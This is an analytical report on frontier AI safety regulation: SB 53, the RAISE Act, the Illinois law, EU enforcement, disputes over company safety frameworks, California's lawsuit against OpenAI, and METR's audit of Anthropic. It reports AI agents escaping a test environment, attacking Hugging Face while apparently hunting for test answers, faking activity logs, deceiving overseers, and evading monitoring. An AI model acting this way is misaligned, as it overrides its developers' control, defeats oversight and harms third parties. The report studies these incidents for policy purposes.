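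Members of the public can't obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), so a campaign group can't use them to build a case the way the Sierra Club did with a refinery's pollution reports. The state may share the reports with legislators and the governor, and from January 2027 Cal OES must produce an anonymised annual summary.

### False statements and redactions

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks.

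An exception covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely but carelessly called a model safe could still be liable. As written, this standard is stricter than the False Claims Act, which requires at least reckless disregard for the truth. It is more lenient than the rule in *Union Oil*, which did not let the refinery blame its reported violations on sampling errors.

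The exception covers statements but not conduct. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework has broken the law, even if its managers honestly believed that someone had run the test.

One objection to the ban on false statements is that it gives companies a reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk, since they can't break the ban by staying silent. The compulsory reports limit this effect, but developers can still say less in interviews and blog posts.

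A developer may redact published documents, without official approval, to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or does not follow its own framework. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The act has no rule for counting violations, and the count could greatly affect the total penalty. ExxonMobil's penalty in Texas, for example, depended on thousands of separate days of violation.

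The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and avoid false statements. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act leaves other remedies in place. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its title page.

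Developers may not retaliate against "covered" employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, managers and certain colleagues, and does not mention journalists. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

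Other employees still have California's general whistleblower protection. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 gives none of them a share of any penalty. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

### What the legislature removed

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that bill would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes that the bill's supporters had accepted to satisfy its opponents. These are the most important:

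| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries sent to Cal OES |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Reportable incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
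| False statements | No good-faith exception | Good-faith exception |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

The auditors would have checked each year whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in an earlier analysis that the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Even under the earlier version, developers would have had about four years without a required audit.

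Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest changes had appeared only the week before.

Critics of the final law mostly object that nobody checks what developers report. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This is a little unfair, because developers must also follow their frameworks and publish the results of their assessments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law more precisely. It accepts that the law binds companies to their commitments, but predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's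 suspicions.

Supporters see the law's light touch as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that AI still lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, so the state should gather information before setting detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, makes a similar case for trusting developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management. But it also expects government bodies to verify what the companies report, and recommends that California become better able to evaluate models. The argument for gathering information first holds only if developers report what the state needs to know.

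### What OpenAI's framework contains

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of a document OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each category except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

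| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help similar to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Removes obstacles that stop small groups from attacking at scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
| CBRN weapons | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help for a novice with basic training to make a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human help |
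| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only when heavily prompted | Roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Exceeds the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

Before release, OpenAI runs tests that roughly indicate whether a model has reached a new threshold. The company says some tests can help rule this out, but passing them does not necessarily mean that a model has reached the threshold. To confirm the results, the company also considers evidence such as human experts' attempts to make the model misbehave, and then makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

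OpenAI itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises not to release the model without further safeguards if the risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasons, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". The framework does not name the person or body that makes the final decision, and refers readers to an appendix of another OpenAI document, the Preparedness Framework, for more detail on how the company governs releases. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the process.

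Some of these promises would be easy to enforce. The attorney general could check whether OpenAI had recorded a justification or published a material change within 30 days. The promise to keep risk at an acceptable level would be much harder to enforce, because the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not assign particular safeguards to each tier. A judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's overall judgment breached its framework, without a numerical limit like those used for pollution.

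The framework also covers internal use only partly. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, "in some cases", to internal models that might evade the company's oversight. SB 53 requires developers to account for catastrophic risk from internal use generally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 use the same basic approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

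New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

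New York's shorter deadline will help only if an incident is reportable. All three states use the same definition of a reportable incident, according to Arnold and Llerena, so they share its gaps.

### The EU's Code and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, with extra duties for models classified as a "systemic risk". A provider can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how it will comply, or comply another way.

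Signatories that provide systemic-risk models must write a safety framework and report on each model, as in California, but they must also keep those reports up to date. OpenAI says it must revise a model's report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. SB 53 requires a new report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

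The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to test a model or order a developer to fix it.

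Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, called the Office's earlier approach "very cooperative" and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

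A request for information is a mild use of these powers, and the Office may find it difficult to do much more at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Some politicians want the Office to be more active. In *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July.

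### Which incidents developers must report

California did not receive a compulsory report of that break-in either. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
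- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights to the state, however capable the model, unless the theft led to an injury or fitted another category. The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but it does not apply to the reporting duty.

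In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to stay inside a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was probably not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They doubted that the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, given the limited financial harm. More generally, they objected that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether the law requires a report, even though reporting is meant to give the government those facts.

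On 10 August a Cal OES official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported that METR, an evaluation organisation, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If few events are reportable, the state cannot easily tell whether an absence of reports means that developers are careful, that they are breaking the law, or that the definition is too narrow.

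### Attempts to widen the definition

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The proposal would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly. A model's conduct would count only if it could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

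That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover a theft of OpenAI's own weights or a model that disabled monitoring inside the company. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so its full proposal goes further than the definition.

State officials can't close the gap alone. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated". Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions, but these only determine which models and companies the law covers. Under the act, the department does not have to review the definition of an incident, and Cal OES cannot widen it by regulation.

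On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would require incidents like those of the summer to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers.

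State senators introduced their own package on the same day. It includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Both proposals would need to pass the legislature before changing what developers must report.

### Grounds for challenging the laws

A change in federal law could limit SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. CSIS reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. That opposition alone does not override state law, and in September 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Mission Local.

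SB 53 also lets Cal OES allow developers to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if it decides the federal standard is at least equivalent. That standard would not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving the information even while developers complied with the law.

A constitutional challenge would probably target the duty to publish, since a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to speak about disputed risks. The argument that an agency had unlawfully handed its decisions to companies failed against the food-ingredient rule. It looks weak here too, because the legislature itself chose to let developers write their frameworks, and each framework binds only the company that wrote it.

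Unlike Safe Harbor, which ended entirely after a successful challenge, SB 53 might survive one in part. The act states that its provisions are severable, so if a court struck down the requirement to publish reports, developers might still have to report incidents to the state.

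## The first challenges to AI safety frameworks

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it. By the end of 2026, Google and xAI had faced complaints about their safety frameworks, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development, and California had sued OpenAI. These disputes are all about how a company behaved, and none is a legal challenge to the laws that let developers write their own frameworks.

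In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes several of the accusations on behalf of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and wants stricter rules. The companies' documents support some of the group's claims better than others.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity.

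OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes a table of capabilities, the risks they create, and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For High cyber capability, the table requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", without any further condition.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said in its introduction that the company was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later, it conceded that OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact. Such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the safeguards report that the framework requires. In a note, OpenAI then called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry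 out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by skipping a safeguard it had promised. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

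OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table next to a mention of long-range autonomy, but in the risk column. A second table suggests requiring a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. That suggestion would add nothing for cybersecurity if High cyber capability were already enough on its own, although it would still matter for biology. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the safeguards and found the role of autonomy unclear.

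The critics still have the better reading. The requirement is in the safeguards column, without the condition that OpenAI later added. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments a safeguards report can use to show that a model is safe. OpenAI could have made that argument in a report, but it treated the lack of autonomy as a reason it didn't need one.

Such a report would have been hard to write, because the evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by Irregular, an AI security company. Apollo Research, an outside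 evaluator, found little deceptive behaviour, but warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do. OpenAI had made this kind of argument about autonomy.

OpenAI was also cautious about cybersecurity but not about long-range autonomy. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was. It could not properly test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on the lack of evidence and assumed the model did not have that capability.

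If a judge preferred the critics' reading, good faith would not help OpenAI much, since SB 53 excuses honest mistakes in statements but not a failure to follow the framework. The accusation assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's binding framework in February, but the company published a separate document for SB 53 in May. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court has ruled on the question. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again asked whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

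OpenAI could probably have avoided the legal argument by openly changing the wording before the release, as SB 53 allows.

### The missing risk tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May led to a second accusation, about its risk tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of the three. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

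OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. Its system cards had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework.

The new framework does not expressly promise to publish tiers, which weakens the accusation. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It committed to recording the results of its assessments in a model report and to publishing "details" in system cards or elsewhere. It also set no tiers for manipulation, so it could not have assigned one.

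For cyber offence, the missing label probably makes little practical difference. The top tier uses almost the same words as the "Critical" cyber threshold in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical. Anyone comparing the two documents could work out that Astra was in Tier 3. The weapons tiers also closely follow the older thresholds for biological and chemical threats.

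Loss of control is a more serious gap. The Preparedness Framework covers parts of this risk, such as a model's ability to speed up AI research, but has no category for loss of control as a whole. According to Forlini, the system cards had no section on it either. Under the new framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category before it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, it seems to have left the result out of the system card, although SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. If it did not, it may have broken its framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and OpenAI did not explain in its published reply.

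OpenAI can argue that the loss-of-control tiers were not ready to use, because the framework calls most of them "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. A court would then have to decide how much a developer can promise in a legally binding document while reserving the right to delay applying it.

### Google's updated Deep Think

The dispute with Google is about when an updated model needs a new safety evaluation. According to Gallagher, Google's framework requires one when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

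When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after Deep Think came out, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start, and that users had access to a frontier model for seven days before Google published its safety report.

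The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. The two scores don't prove it either. One is for a mode that takes longer to reason and the other is for the ordinary version of a model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. But the passage Gallagher quotes is about the size of the improvement, not its cause, and an increase of more than 50 percentage points looks material.

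Google's second answer is a partial defence. The quoted commitment is to evaluate a model, not to publish the results, but SB 53 separately requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Gallagher is right about the underlying model, the report came only a week late, and Gallagher mentions no official action over the delay. The delay matters less than the fact that Google was the first to judge whether its own update was big enough to need a new report. Outsiders had only a test score and a release date as evidence for questioning that judgment.

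### xAI's 50 per cent limit

xAI's framework contained a rule of a kind that is rare in these documents, a number. According to Gallagher, the version it published in August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when someone puts pressure on it. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent.

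xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they take actions and do not just answer questions. She is probably right about the risk, but the legal question would be what the framework covered. If it made no exception for coding models, xAI broke its rule by a wide margin. If it limited the rule to general assistants, the release was allowed and the rule was too narrow.

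Either way, xAI did not break SB 53, because Newsom had not yet signed it. At the time, the framework was a voluntary promise. The leading American AI companies had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such documents, and xAI's first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but her comparison with the limit makes sense only if it measures dishonesty.) In Gujarat, many of the false pollution readings were also just below the legal limit. A single score can't show that anyone adjusted a model or a test to pass, though it is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the measurement.

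### Anthropic's two frameworks

Gallagher considered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. It committed Anthropic in advance to put certain safeguards in place, or pause, if a model reached certain capabilities. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirements.

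Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner than the voluntary one, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. SB 53 requires a framework to address safeguards, so one that ignored them would be unlawful. She presumably objects that Anthropic described its safeguards in general terms and kept the choice of safeguards for itself, which the law permits.

OpenAI has made a similar division. It writes that its Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further. The legal document is broader in one respect, since only it has a category for loss of control. Still, lawyers at any developer have a reason to advise this arrangement, because breaking a detailed promise in the binding document can lead to a penalty of $1 million, while the same promise in a voluntary policy is much easier to withdraw.

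In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained in remarks Gallagher quotes that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

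Karnofsky's account is valuable because he had little to gain by admitting the problem. If the company that would have to pause also runs the test, a strict rule can bias the result. Dropping the pause reduces the pressure on the company, but it also removes the rule's main protection if a model turns out to be dangerous.

Critics such as Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had expected this. They wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing firms that pay for expensive training would not accept promises that reduced their returns. Gallagher agrees with Karnofsky about much of the cause. She thinks the pause failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because it was a bad rule. But she concludes that companies should not write the standard at all, whereas Anthropic concluded that it should give up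 the promise. She argues that an auditor would not solve the problem, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a framework it had designed to be easy to follow.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's approach, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to write the best standards into law. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should probably not write the technical details. She points to financial accounting, where an independent body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it; AI has no such body.

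Anthropic's change appears to have been lawful, since SB 53 lets a developer weaken even its binding framework. But SB 53 still partly constrains the voluntary policy, because it also prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have taken a greater legal risk by keeping the promise on its website with no intention of honouring it.

### Breaking a rule, reading it narrowly and rewriting it

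Gallagher sorts the companies' conduct into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. A slightly different division fits the documents better, because several of the companies could argue that they were following the rules as written.

| Dispute | Kind | What could change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow interpretation | A court could find the wording clear, which would make it a breach |
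| OpenAI's missing tiers | Narrow interpretation | It would be a breach if OpenAI never assessed loss of control |
| Google's Deep Think | Narrow interpretation | It would be a late report if Deep Think ran on a new model |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | Apparent breach | The framework might have exempted coding models |
| Anthropic's pause | Rewriting | Nothing, since Anthropic announced the change |

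SB 53 prohibits developers from breaking the rules in their frameworks but lets them rewrite those rules openly. A narrow interpretation of a rule is illegal only if the attorney general sues and a judge rejects it. That could take years, and the model may be obsolete by then. No independent body can settle what a framework means before a model is released. At OpenAI, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is unclear.

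A developer that doubts it can keep a promise therefore does best to rewrite it early. The public can at least see the change, but this gives the most cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

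Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or many people. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, any profits from those practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

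The first claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading, alleging that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models during testing, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it only learned that it had lost control days later, when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, it supports the state's claim that oversight was far from constant.

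The complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances, but their exact wording will probably matter. A company that says it uses secure test environments may be describing its usual practice or guaranteeing a result, and a guarantee is much easier to prove false.

Bonta also alleges that the July attack was one of many. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Some of the gap could come from counting minor incidents in one total and not the other. The state says it can't check, because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

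OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep sharing information, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He added that the company had, since July, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

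The point about other developers may help OpenAI answer the claim that its conduct was unfair, if it can show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said about itself. The improvements since July could persuade a judge that a broad order is no longer necessary, but they do not make the earlier assurances true.

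The state has not brought a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and the penalties Xinhua reports are for unfair competition. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another law can make a business practice "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The older laws have some advantages for the state. It does not have to show that the break-in was a reportable incident under SB 53, and a state official had already said it was not. Under nuisance law, a court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53's main sanction is a fine. Each fine under the older laws is small. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could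 be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for each person who saw a misleading statement.

Bonta's approach resembles the FTC's under Safe Harbor, when the agency treated a broken privacy promise as a deception of consumers. It does not require an AI-specific law, so it could also apply to voluntary policies like Anthropic's. But it works best against a specific promise, so the state has less to use against a company that says little about its testing.

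OpenAI's binding framework also has a security section, published two months before the attack, in which the company described continuous monitoring of its systems and wrote that models run in isolated environments with outside connections restricted "by default". The passage is mainly about protecting models from theft, and "by default" leaves room for exceptions. But if Bonta proves his allegations about the test environment, he may have grounds for a further claim that OpenAI did not follow its framework.

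## Outside checks on AI developers' claims

No American law now in force requires AI developers to let outsiders check whether they follow their safety frameworks. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and members of Congress have proposed going further. For now, American developers choose which evaluators to invite and how much to show them, and outsiders learn much of the rest from employees.

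More than 100 experts from 30 countries guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. According to Gallagher's summary, the experts found that 12 frontier companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The experts were still uncertain how well the frameworks worked, and outsiders had done only limited checks on whether companies complied.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

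METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has carried out several of these checks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to the study. According to METR's website, AI companies also give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers usually charge for.

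Its work at Anthropic later in 2026 looked only at how much AI was speeding up AI development. The risk is that each model helps build the next one too quickly for safety work to keep up. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this. The company writes the threshold itself, and a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers how the company had recently changed it.

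Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff into the work, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa, a consultant, in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

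METR published its findings on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase in speed.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. METR's confidence therefore depends a good deal on evidence it could not publish.

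### What the August report left out

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate there of just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

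In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, went further, writing in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but attributed this to the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than to anything it had observed in current models.

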